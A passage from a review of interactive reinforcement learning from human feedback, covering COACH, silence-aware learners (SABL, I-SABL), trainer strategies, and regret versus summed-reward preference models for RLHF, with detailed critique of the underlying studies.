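The fork shows why. If the dog chooses the best action nine times out of ten and the worst action otherwise, V is 9 and the advantages are +1 and −9. These average zero (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9), so they add no net credit to earlier actions. The signs alone average +0.8, so the trace rewards whatever the dog did before.

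*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH gives every decision in an episode the same weight, whereas the theorem gives a decision made t steps into the episode a weight of γᵗ. COACH therefore behaves as if future rewards were not discounted, and can settle on a policy that gives later rewards too much weight for the task. The paper's version, E-COACH, multiplies each signal by γᵗ and passes credit back to all earlier actions in the episode without reducing it for older ones.

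E-COACH provably converges whether the trainer's feedback is a reward, an advantage, or a label that is 1 for a correct action and 0 for any other. With rewards, adding up the later signals gives an estimate of the action value. With advantages, the later signals cancel out on average and leave only the judgement of the action itself.

The proof for labels assumes that following the target policy earns a 1 at every step forever, which is not true of a task that ends at a door. E-COACH maximises the sum of feedback, so on the three-by-three grid it would favour cycling between tiles C and D, which earns net positive feedback (a return of about 5.3), over going into the house (1.9).

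### How well can trainers see the policy?

To give exact advantages, a trainer would need to read the learner's policy directly. MacGlashan and colleagues note that, in practice, trainers estimate it from the learner's actions. Misjudging the learner's general level does little harm to COACH, because it shifts the ratings of all the actions in a state by the same amount, but a mistake about what the learner will do after a particular action is more serious.

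For example, the bad dog's step to the left has an advantage of +4.8 only if the dog then goes round the grass. If the dog would turn back and cross the grass as before, the step has an action value of about 0.4 and a slightly negative advantage. Participants had never seen this dog in the left corner, so those who praised the step were probably guessing that it was the start of the route round the grass.

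People seem to be good at judging general progress. Participants in the 2015 experiment by Ho and colleagues closely tracked their scripted dog's ability. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) asked 34 people to estimate, as a percentage, how far the cleaning robot and the medication-pushing robot had learned their tasks. Their estimates rose from the early videos to the late ones. They rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner early on and the medication-pushing robot as faster later, which matched the actual learning curves.

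Their ideas about how the robots made decisions were less reliable. The cleaning robot used simple Q-learning, yet participants described it as calculating a path or dividing the room into quadrants. In an earlier interview study with nine people, the goals that interviewees attributed to the learner included reaching the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. A trainer with such beliefs may praise a lucky move as part of a plan and expect the learner to repeat it elsewhere. However, the participants only watched, so Hilpert and colleagues could not test whether these beliefs would affect feedback.

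It is also hard to tell whether a particular lesson has helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people used corrections, rather than evaluative feedback, to teach a program to collect coloured balls and avoid lava. After each of five rounds, the system selected the ready-made policy that best agreed with the participant's corrections so far. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which one to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the program worse.

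Some participants saw the old and updated policies on the board where they had just given their corrections. When an update lowered the average score across 18 boards, they correctly kept the old policy only 42.0% of the time. Another group saw the policies on a board where the policies' scores differed most, and was right 72.7% of the time. Solomon and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps.

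That may be part of the reason, but an update can also help on one board and do harm on others. In a group that accepted every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the score on the correction board, but only 65% improved the average across all boards. So some participants who accepted a harmful update may have correctly judged what they saw. A trainer who watches a learner only where they have just taught it could still easily overestimate its policy. They would then expect too much of it elsewhere and scold it for behaviour that has not become worse.

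Trainers can see learning where there is none. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of robot teaching, including some in which the robot did not learn from the teacher. Scripted movements and a responsive gaze were enough to make teachers think the robot was adapting, and they changed their timing and exaggerated their demonstrations to help it. Teachers may also miss real learning, because a robot that learns continuously may show no visible change for some time. Dallas and colleagues describe their review as preliminary, but it suggests that feedback depends on the policy a trainer believes the learner has, which may differ from its actual policy.

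### What happens when praise tapers off?

TAMER can unlearn a behaviour when praise for it fades. For example, the robot had learned to stay still beside a ball, but moved off after a single modest reward. With COACH, any positive signal for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still, however much praise it received before.

That robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach it five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three were responses to a ball, such as following it or hiding from it. The fourth was going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. For the fifth, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and then gave it one large reward. The robot later went to the cylinder without the ball.

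TAMER learned the first three behaviours but kept forgetting parts of them, so the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback. It failed to learn the other two. In the back-and-forth task, it forgot some of its training with the ball while learning about the cylinder.

The failure with the lure had more to do with how far back each algorithm assigned credit than with fading praise. The trainer's large reward used a COACH trace that faded by only 0.01% per step, so an action from two minutes earlier still received about 70% of the credit. TAMER looked back only 0.8 seconds. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and tapered the praise on purpose, and the researchers designed the ball-and-cylinder scene to expose the problem. The results therefore show what tapering can do to TAMER, but not how often an ordinary trainer would cause the same problem.

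*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) combined COACH with a neural network that learned from Minecraft screen images. Two of the authors trained the resulting program, Deep COACH, to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes of training and fewer than 100 feedback signals. The original COACH could not reliably do either task, and Deep TAMER sometimes forgot what it had learned and never recovered.

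The trainers gave Deep COACH less feedback as it improved, and Arumugam and colleagues present this as policy-dependent feedback. But this decline has the same possible explanations as any other decline in feedback, and the trainers knew how the algorithm was supposed to work. The researchers left tests with inexperienced trainers for later work. The trainers' early feedback was also mostly negative, unlike that of the people who trained Sophie in the kitchen task.

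Deep COACH also departs from the theory behind it. It stores stretches of behaviour that end with a signal from the trainer and learns from them repeatedly. Each time it reuses a stretch, it corrects for how likely the current policy is to take the same actions, but it leaves the feedback unchanged. In the advantage model, praise for a middling action becomes out of date once the learner can do better. Deep COACH would keep learning from that praise, as Deep TAMER would.

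### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one appears to have directly replicated the 2017 dog experiment, although later work often relies on it. Wang's thesis describes the same data. Metz and colleagues state as a fact that people adapt their feedback to the policy they observe. Shah and colleagues, more cautiously, wanted an algorithm that works with several kinds of feedback because nobody knows in advance which kind a trainer will choose.

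*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) provides some newer evidence from people who gave real-time feedback to programs playing three games. The study investigated the hypothesis that trainers reward mere attempts at first and later expect results. It used an image-recognition network to group similar stretches of play, then checked whether they had received similar ratings. In a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, there was no clear match between similar play and similar ratings. The mismatch was less obvious in Bowling, where each game is shorter and the picture changes little.

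This fits the idea that trainers' standards rise, but it is weaker evidence than the dog experiment. The analysis compared ratings of similar-looking play without separating early ratings from late ones. Careless or delayed responses would produce the same mismatch, and so would differences in play that mattered to the trainers but that the network did not detect.

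## What does silence mean, and does it depend on the trainer?

A trainer can respond to a wrong action by scolding the learner, or by saying nothing and withholding a reward. Cobot counted silence as a reward of zero, while TAMER, Advise and COACH ignore it. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argued that silence can be as informative as praise or blame if the learner knows the trainer's habits.

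### Four training strategies

Loftin and colleagues call such a habit a training strategy. They define four, based on whether the trainer responds to more than half of the learner's right actions and whether the trainer responds to more than half of its wrong ones.

| Strategy | After a right action | After a wrong action | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually rewards | Usually punishes | Little or nothing |
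| Reward-focused | Usually rewards | Usually stays silent | The action was wrong |
| Punishment-focused | Usually stays silent | Usually punishes | The action was right |
| Inactive | Usually stays silent | Usually stays silent | Little or nothing |

The reward-focused strategy is common in dog training. Trainers hand out treats freely and rarely punish, because they have found that punishment has more side effects. A dog trained this way can take a missing treat as a sign that it did something wrong.

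### How much one silence is worth

In the model that Loftin and colleagues propose, the trainer first judges whether the action matches the target policy, and misjudges it with probability ε. If the action seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise rewards it. If it seems wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise punishes it. The probability of silence is therefore

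(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− after a right action, and

εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− after a wrong one.

Take a reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9.

| Response | Probability after a right action | Probability after a wrong action | Effect on the odds that the action is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.855 | 0.045 | Multiplies them by 19 |
| Punishment | 0.005 | 0.095 | Divides them by 19 |
| Silence | 0.14 | 0.86 | Divides them by 6.1 |

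Silence is about six times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. Two silences for the same action divide the odds that it was right by about 38, which makes them stronger evidence than one punishment. A reward multiplies these odds by (1 − ε)/ε and a punishment divides them by the same factor, whatever the trainer's strategy, because the silence rates μ+ and μ− cancel out. If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so it is no evidence of whether an action was right.

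The algorithm SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) applies these probabilities after every action. Suppose a learner has four possible actions, one of which is right, and initially gives each a 25% chance of being right. The learner moves up, and the trainer stays silent. If SABL assumes the reward-focused trainer above, the probability that "up" is right falls to 5%. If it assumes a punishment-focused trainer, with the two silence rates swapped, the probability rises to 67%. If it assumes a balanced trainer, with equal silence rates, the probability stays at 25%.

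The four labels are coarser than the model. If μ+ is 0.1, a trainer with a μ− of 0.49 counts as balanced and one with a μ− of 0.51 as reward-focused. Yet silence is 3.9 times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one for the first trainer, and 4.1 times as likely for the second, which is almost the same evidence. A learner can therefore benefit from interpreting the silences of some balanced trainers too, as Loftin and colleagues point out. Errors make silence less informative. With ε = 0.2, the value in some of their simulations, the factor of 6.1 drops to 2.8.

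### Learning a trainer's habits

SABL needs the silence rates in advance. A second version, I-SABL (Inferring SABL), estimates them during training. Suppose earlier rewards have shown that "left" is the right action in one situation. The learner can then review how the trainer responded to all its actions there. If the trainer rewarded most moves to the left and ignored most of the others, the trainer's strategy is probably reward-focused. The learner can use that to interpret silence in situations where it does not yet know the right action.

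I-SABL alternates between guessing the policy and guessing the strategy. It starts with a random policy and calculates how well each combination of μ+ and μ− would explain the feedback if that policy were the target. Then, in each situation, it picks the action with the highest score:

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences.

It repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The ratio β/α is the value of one silence, measured in rewards. For the reward-focused trainer above, the ratio is ln(0.14/0.86)/ln(19), or about −0.62, so each silence counts against an action about three-fifths as much as a punishment does. For the punishment-focused trainer, the ratio is +0.62.

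Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms with simulated trainers on a 15-by-15 grid. The trainer wanted the learner to reach one of 48 possible goals, and might also want it to avoid one or both of two types of obstacle, which made 192 possible target policies. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner rated the correct policy most likely.

| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
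|---|---|---|---|
| SABL, assuming balanced | 46.7 | 152.8 | 190.9 |
| SABL, assuming reward-focused | 67.3 | 65.0 | Usually failed |
| SABL, assuming punishment-focused | 65.6 | Usually failed | 51.3 |
| I-SABL | 44.4 | 68.7 | 76.2 |

Ignoring silence slows learning when the trainer is often silent, but a learner that misreads silence may never learn the task. In most cases, I-SABL performed nearly as well as the version with the correct assumption about silence. With a punishment-focused trainer, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit signals, because the trainer went quiet as the learner improved and I-SABL interpreted the silence as approval. The simulated trainers followed the same model that the learners assumed, so these results show how much a learner could gain if people behaved that way.

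### Which strategies did people use?

To find out how people behave, Loftin and colleagues had them train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. The dog stood in the centre, and every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge. The dog ran up, down, left or right, and the rat fled if the dog picked the correct side. Trainers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. They ended the session when they thought the dog had learned the task or would not improve, and each session started with an untrained dog.

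The researchers ran two studies with volunteers recruited from a senior game-design class at North Carolina State University, the mailing list of its computer science department, and two online dog-training communities (a Facebook group about positive reinforcement and a Japanese dog forum). They also ran eight studies on Mechanical Turk, where workers earned $0.25, plus a bonus of $0.25 or $0.75 if the dog learned the correct response to at least 90% of the rats. Some workers trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog, some saw how much of the policy was correct, and some heard the dog cry when they punished it.

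| Sessions | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive | Share reward-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, dog | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 | 55% |
| Crowd workers, $0.25 bonus: dog | 151 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| Robot | 188 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 10% |
| Snake | 64 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9% |
| Arrow | 43 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 12% |
| Dog, accuracy shown | 32 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8% |
| Dog, cries when punished | 18 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 24% |
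| Crowd workers, $0.75 bonus: dog | 46 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Dog, accuracy shown | 38 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15% |
| Dog, cries when punished | 33 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 24% |

More than half of the volunteers' sessions were reward-focused, whereas crowd workers used a balanced strategy in 151 of their 178 sessions with the ordinary dog and the smaller bonus. Hardly anyone in either group relied mainly on punishment.

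*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the research, mistakenly lists the volunteers' 227 sessions as 227 participants. Only about 100 volunteers completed a session. The 2015 article gives a total of 105, although its figures for the two studies add up to 97. With either total, the average volunteer contributed more than two sessions, so the 125 reward-focused sessions came from far fewer than 125 people.

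Most trainers kept to one strategy. Loftin and colleagues split each session in half and found the same strategy in both halves in 122 of 144 sessions in the first volunteer study and 76 of 83 in the second. The most common change, in ten sessions of the first study, was from reward-focused to balanced. Those trainers may have started punishing mistakes once the dog mostly behaved well, to preserve what it had learned.

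### Experience, appearance, cries and pay

In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use a reward-focused strategy (p < 0.05). The second study had only four participants without such experience, too few to test this well. Dog trainers were more common in that study, and about three-quarters of its sessions began as reward-focused, compared with 44% in the first.

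The learner's appearance did not significantly affect how people trained it. Loftin and colleagues had expected people to be more reluctant to punish a dog than a machine, but strategies were similar for the dog and the robot (p > 0.21) and for the snake and the arrow (p = 0.10). Among people who had never trained a dog, a reward-focused strategy seemed somewhat more common with the dog than with the robot. The researchers suggest empathy as a reason but call the evidence weak.

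The dog's cry may have made people more reluctant to punish. Across both bonus levels, 17 of 71 sessions with the crying dog were reward-focused (24%), compared with 30 of 230 with the ordinary dog (13%). The researchers found no significant difference between the versions of the task, but they analysed the bonus levels separately, and in one test they compared the crying dog with the accuracy display instead of the ordinary dog. The evidence is only suggestive, because several sessions could come from the same person and the researchers could not check whether participants had their speakers on.

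Loftin and colleagues go further and conclude that both the cry and the accuracy display made people more likely to use a reward-focused strategy. Their figures do not support this for the accuracy display. The share of reward-focused sessions was lower than with the ordinary dog at the $0.25 bonus and higher at the $0.75 bonus.

Tripling the bonus had little apparent effect. With the ordinary dog, 85% of sessions were balanced at $0.25 and 88% at $0.75. However, every crowd worker could earn a bonus for an accurate dog, so the comparison cannot show what they would have done without a bonus.

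### Did interpreting silence help people teach?

The first volunteer study tested SABL against two learners that averaged the numerical feedback for each action. One ignored silence, like TAMER, and the other counted it as zero, like Cobot. SABL learned the correct response to all 12 rat positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the TAMER-like learner and 19% for the Cobot-like one (p < 0.01).

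Silence cannot explain SABL's lead over the TAMER-like learner, because SABL ignored silence too. It was set to assume a balanced strategy, in which silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions. With that setting, its formula is the same as Advise's for a single right action, with C = 1 − ε. A more likely reason for the lead is that SABL counted only the last signal for each action, while the other two learners added up every key press. This let SABL's trainers correct a slip immediately.

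The second study tests this directly, because it compared SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the full policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23% (p < 0.01). The two needed a similar number of actions to get half or three-quarters of the policy right, but I-SABL needed fewer to get all of it right (p = 0.01). This makes sense, because I-SABL needs enough explicit feedback to infer the trainer's strategy before it can use silence.

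The participants suited I-SABL well, since most were reward-focused. SABL's success rate fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second, which Loftin and colleagues attribute to the larger share of dog trainers, whose silences SABL ignored. I-SABL's lead would probably have been smaller with mostly balanced crowd workers. The researchers tested the TAMER-like and Cobot-like learners only in the first study, so we don't know how I-SABL would have compared with them.

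Trainers also made mistakes. Loftin and colleagues estimated an average error rate ε of 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 for the crowd workers who trained dogs and robots. Some participants said they had pressed the wrong key or responded at the wrong moment. With a new rat every two seconds, a late response could easily count as feedback on the next action. The estimates cover only actions that received explicit feedback, because nobody can tell whether a silence was a mistake.

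### Why the pool does not reveal the strategy

Differences other than background may explain why the dog trainers seemed to withhold praise to show disapproval and the crowd workers did not. The crowd workers had a financial reason to give the dog as much information as possible, while the students received course credit for taking part. The Facebook group was about positive reinforcement, so its members had probably chosen rewards over punishment before the study. Their strategy may reflect that conviction more than their experience, and trainers from another tradition might punish more.

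Loftin and colleagues compared the volunteers by experience, not by where they had recruited them. Their two accounts of recruitment for the second study also differ. According to the 2014 version, all the participants came from dog-training forums, but according to the 2015 article, they came from the same three sources as in the first study, in different proportions.

Many people are also missing from the results. Of the 126 people who joined the first volunteer study, 71 completed at least one session and 51 trained at least two learners. In the second, 26 of 43 completed a session and 18 trained at least two learners. Those who left may have been the ones whose dogs learned slowly. A reward-focused trainer would be more likely to have a slow dog if its algorithm ignored silence. Dropout could therefore distort both the mix of strategies and the comparison of algorithms.

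The researchers filtered the crowd workers' sessions more strictly than the volunteers'. Both groups had to press the button to end the session, but a crowd worker's session counted only if the dog had also learned at least half of the policy. This rule was meant to exclude people who did the minimum for their pay. But about half the crowd workers' dogs used the balanced version of SABL, which learns slowly from reward-focused trainers. The filter may therefore have removed some of those trainers and made the crowd look more balanced than it was. It may also have lowered the estimated error rate, since careless trainers would be less likely to pass.

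It is hard to tell how many people this affected. The 2015 article lists 162 workers for the task with the snake but reports only 76 sessions, which would mean at least 86 workers contributed none. For the three tasks that varied the learner's appearance, it lists 444 workers, whereas *Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, gives 211.

The strongest evidence against linking a participant pool to a training strategy comes from another study by the same group. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues asked 30 Mechanical Turk workers to teach a virtual dog commands such as "move the red bag to the blue room". The dog had to walk through several rooms and push objects, so each task took many steps. In the breakdown by command, 249 of 307 training sessions were inactive and only five were balanced. Crowd workers had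 used a balanced strategy in most sessions of the rat task, but here they were usually silent. They still taught the dog successfully in 90% of the tasks.

The difference probably comes from the task. Each rat was a separate problem, and the dog's response had no effect on which rat came next, so silence could hardly mean "keep going". In the house, the dog often took many correct steps in a row without feedback, and trainers had little reason to comment on each one. The classification also works differently in the house, because a trainer who watches the dog cross three rooms and rewards it only on arrival counts as inactive, even though the silence on the way may have meant approval.

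Trainers were also silent more often when the dog moved quickly. When it took large, quick steps, 100 of 104 sessions were inactive, compared with 43 of 64 when it took small, slow steps. Some trainers may therefore have been silent because they had too little time to respond. Trainers also went quiet after the dog succeeded. In 90% of the cases where a trainer switched from a punishment-focused to an inactive strategy, the dog had already carried out the command correctly. Peng and colleagues think these trainers had stopped teaching and were checking what the dog had learned.

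### Can the instructions settle what silence means?

An experimenter could tell trainers how the learner will interpret silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. Their 26 volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. When the volunteers had no instructions about silence, they gave no feedback on 30% of the actions.

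The researchers then told half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that silence would mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same games again, mirrored so that the volunteers would not recognise them. Afterwards, the researchers used each person's feedback to train a learner that combined Advise with game rewards.

Training worked best when the learner counted silence as approval, even with volunteers who had been told it would mean the opposite. The results do not show that a learner must match its interpretation of silence to the instructions given to trainers, although Zhang and colleagues cite this study as evidence for that in their 2021 survey.

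They do not show that people naturally use silence as approval either. The experimenters played the games in the videos, and their moves were better than random. Even without human feedback, a learner that counted every move in the videos as good did better than one that counted every move as bad. Counting silence as approval could therefore help simply by steering the learner towards the experimenters' moves. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests in games with a different mix of good and bad moves.

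Telling trainers that silence meant "good" made their feedback less useful, perhaps because it conflicted with how they would otherwise have responded. On one of the two boards, learners averaged 462 points per game with feedback from the uninstructed volunteers, 459 when trainers were told that silence meant "bad", and 447 when they were told it meant "good". On the other board, the averages were 413, 410 and 371.

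### Silences that the model leaves out

SABL and I-SABL assume that a trainer's silence rates stay the same throughout a session. However, one volunteer in the rat task described rewarding every correct response at first and only some of them later, while ignoring mistakes throughout. If SABL used the settings for the reward-focused trainer from the worked example (ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9), the evidence from silences would outweigh the evidence from rewards on average once this trainer rewarded fewer than about four in ten correct actions. SABL would then lower its estimate that an action it had learned correctly was correct. I-SABL can revise its estimate of the silence rates, but it fits one pair of rates to the whole session, so it would be slow to adjust to the change.

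A trainer may also look away. If this happens at random, the model can allow for it, because it raises the rate of silence after both right and wrong actions. A reward-focused trainer who misses 30% of the dog's actions is 2.3 times as likely to be silent after a wrong action as after a right one, instead of 6.1 times. A trainer who leaves the room for five minutes is harder to handle, because I-SABL would count every silence in that time as evidence. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues that accounts for inattentive trainers.

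People also stay silent for other reasons. In the 2026 study by Hilpert and colleagues, some participants gave no feedback because they wanted to let the robot explore, and others because it had already mastered the task. One participant had run out of ideas. A robot that always interpreted silence as approval, or always as criticism, would misunderstand some of its teachers.

The same problem arises with chatbots, because users rate few of the answers they receive. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts how likely an answer is to receive a "Love" reaction. Over ten past updates of the chatbot, its predictions correlated closely with the actual rate of these reactions (r = 0.95). This shows that sparse praise can predict further praise, but it doesn't show what users who did not react this way thought. The researchers warn that the model, used alone,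 would mainly favour a positive tone.

*WildReward* (2026) instead looks for approval or disapproval in the user's next message. If the user just moves on to another question, the labelling instructions treat their attitude as unclear and suggest labelling the answer positive or negative based on its quality. This avoids guessing what the silence meant, but the label is no longer the user's feedback.

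Experience with an agent may also change what silence means. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users of a coding agent were more likely to let it work without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. This resembles a shift towards a punishment-focused strategy, in which an uninterrupted step counts as acceptable. Silence can safely be read this way only if the user is still watching, and someone who has switched on automatic approval may not be.

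## Do comparisons fit their models better than praise and blame?

When a person chooses the better of two recorded clips, their reaction time does not matter, and they do not have to decide whether to punish a mistake or ignore it. Much of the field now collects feedback this way. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train programs that played games and controlled simulated robots. Developers of language models then adopted the method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For language models, people read two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.

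According to Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, people often find it easier to rank behaviours than to demonstrate a good one. Praising a behaviour is also often easier than demonstrating one, so the advantage of comparisons over praise has more to do with how trainers use the rating scale. Suppose a trainer would rate two clips 0.9 and 0.6 in a good mood, and 0.3 and 0 in a bad one. Asked to choose between them, the trainer would pick the first clip in either mood. A learner that records only the choice does not have to correct for how generous the trainer is.

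### From a choice to a reward

To learn from choices, most programs use a preference model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each clip a score, f, and the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

e^f₁ / (e^f₁ + e^f₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f₁ − f₂)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%.

The formula does not specify what the score measures, but designers usually assume that it is the sum of the rewards in the clip, under a reward function that the person has in mind but the learner cannot see. The learner therefore treats each choice as evidence about that function rather than as a reward. It looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely, then learns a policy that maximises it.

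Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people do not choose by summed reward. Suppose the dog on the three-by-three grid gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the house. In one clip it walks from A through B and C to D, next to the door. In the other it walks back from D to A over the same tiles. Each clip has a summed reward of −3, so the usual model predicts that half of all viewers will prefer the clip in which the dog walks away from the house.

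Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead compare regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret = sum over the steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

The stars mean that the values assume the best possible policy from then on. If every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the terms in the middle cancel and leave

regret = V*(start) − (summed reward + V*(end)).

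| | Walking from A to D | Walking from D to A |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −3 | −3 |
| Best possible return from the start | −4 | −1 |
| Best possible return from the end | −1 | −4 |
| Regret | −4 − (−3 − 1) = 0 | −1 − (−3 − 4) = 6 |

Each step in the wrong direction adds 2 to the regret, one for the step and one for the step needed to undo it. The clip's score is its regret with the sign reversed, so the model predicts that 99.8% of viewers will prefer the dog that is heading home. This figure depends on the scale of the rewards. If the reward for each step were −0.1, the regret would be 0.6 and the prediction only 65%, so researchers fit the scale to people's answers before they compare models.

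Regret is closely related to the advantage, but it is measured against the best policy rather than the learner's current one, so the regret of a given behavior does not change as the learner improves.

### What choices cannot reveal

The two models also differ in what a learner can find out from unlimited data. If people do compare summed rewards, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choice between any two clips of equal length. Walking now earns the dog 1 instead of −1, and both clips add up to +3. But the best policy is now to keep walking forever and never enter the house. The learner cannot tell from comparisons of equally long clips which of these reward functions the person has in mind.

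Knox and colleagues found that this made the summed-reward model fail badly in grid tasks that ended at a goal, unless they added a workaround. They suspect this is one reason researchers often make every attempt the same length. Regret does not have this problem, because adding 2 to every reward changes which steps are best and therefore which clip has the lower regret. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always contain enough information to find the best policies.

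The summed-reward model has another difficulty when people choose very consistently. A gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability gains 0.5 on average, so it is better than declining, which pays nothing. If the prize were 9, the gamble would lose 0.5 on average, and declining would be better. Someone who always prefers the higher summed reward ranks winning above declining and declining above losing in both cases, so their choices never show whether to gamble. The choices of someone who goes by regret do show this, because they prefer even a lost gamble to declining when the prize is 11, and prefer declining to even a won gamble when the prize is 9.

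*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by summed reward. In the dog's case, the learner can explain the choices perfectly by giving each step towards the house a reward of 0 and each step away a reward of −2. A dog that maximises these rewards goes home, so the mistake is harmless. But rewards of 1.5 and −0.5 explain choices between equally long clips just as well, and they create a positive cycle again, because pacing between C and D earns 1 per lap.

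### Which model fits people?

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people, using a game in which a van makes a delivery on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each step cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Participants learned these amounts by reading instructions and driving the van. They then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips, choosing "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

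The researchers recruited 143 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and paid them $5 each. They excluded 58 who did poorly on questions about the game, and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 usable answers.

The researchers measured fit by the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual answer. A lower value means a better fit.

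| Model | Loss on answers not used for fitting |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The losses correspond to a typical probability, assigned to the answer people gave, of about 54% for summed reward and 57% for regret. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because even a perfect prediction of a "same" answer has a loss of 0.69. The researchers also deliberately chose many pairs on which the models disagreed. This makes the test more informative, but the figures don't show how much the choice of model matters for ordinary clips.

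A separate analysis supports the idea that people consider more than the reward within a clip. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, participants tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, programs that assumed regret, the better model, also learned near-optimal driving more often than programs that assumed summed reward. With about 180 or more answers, both always learned it. But the researchers had collected some of those answers specifically to help the summed-reward model. With only the first round of data, that model had produced driving worse than random.

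Two features of the study favour the regret model. The model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, and the researchers kept only participants who had shown that they understood the game. Participants also knew the exact rewards, which people judging a real robot or chatbot do not. But the researchers designed the game so that the best route was hard to work out from most squares, which should have made regret harder to judge.

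The outcome of every action in the game was certain, so the study could not show whether people prefer a good decision with bad luck to a bad decision with good luck. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can prefer either, depending on how an experimenter trains them or words the question.

### Changing the person to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit a chosen preference model more closely. They used the delivery game again and randomly assigned participants to groups.

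In the first experiment, some participants saw each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen, though nobody told them to use it. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it to choose. In a follow-up, people received the same training but then judged a different game, in which a spaceship had to reach the Earth.

The simplest intervention changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage answers based on summed reward, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and for answers based on regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making". They also tried new questions in a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. In that version, they distinguished regret from a third model, the change in expected return,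 which also counts luck.

| What the researchers changed | Target model | People: changed / control | Did answers move towards the target? | Did the learner find a better reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, a worse one |
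| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
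| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

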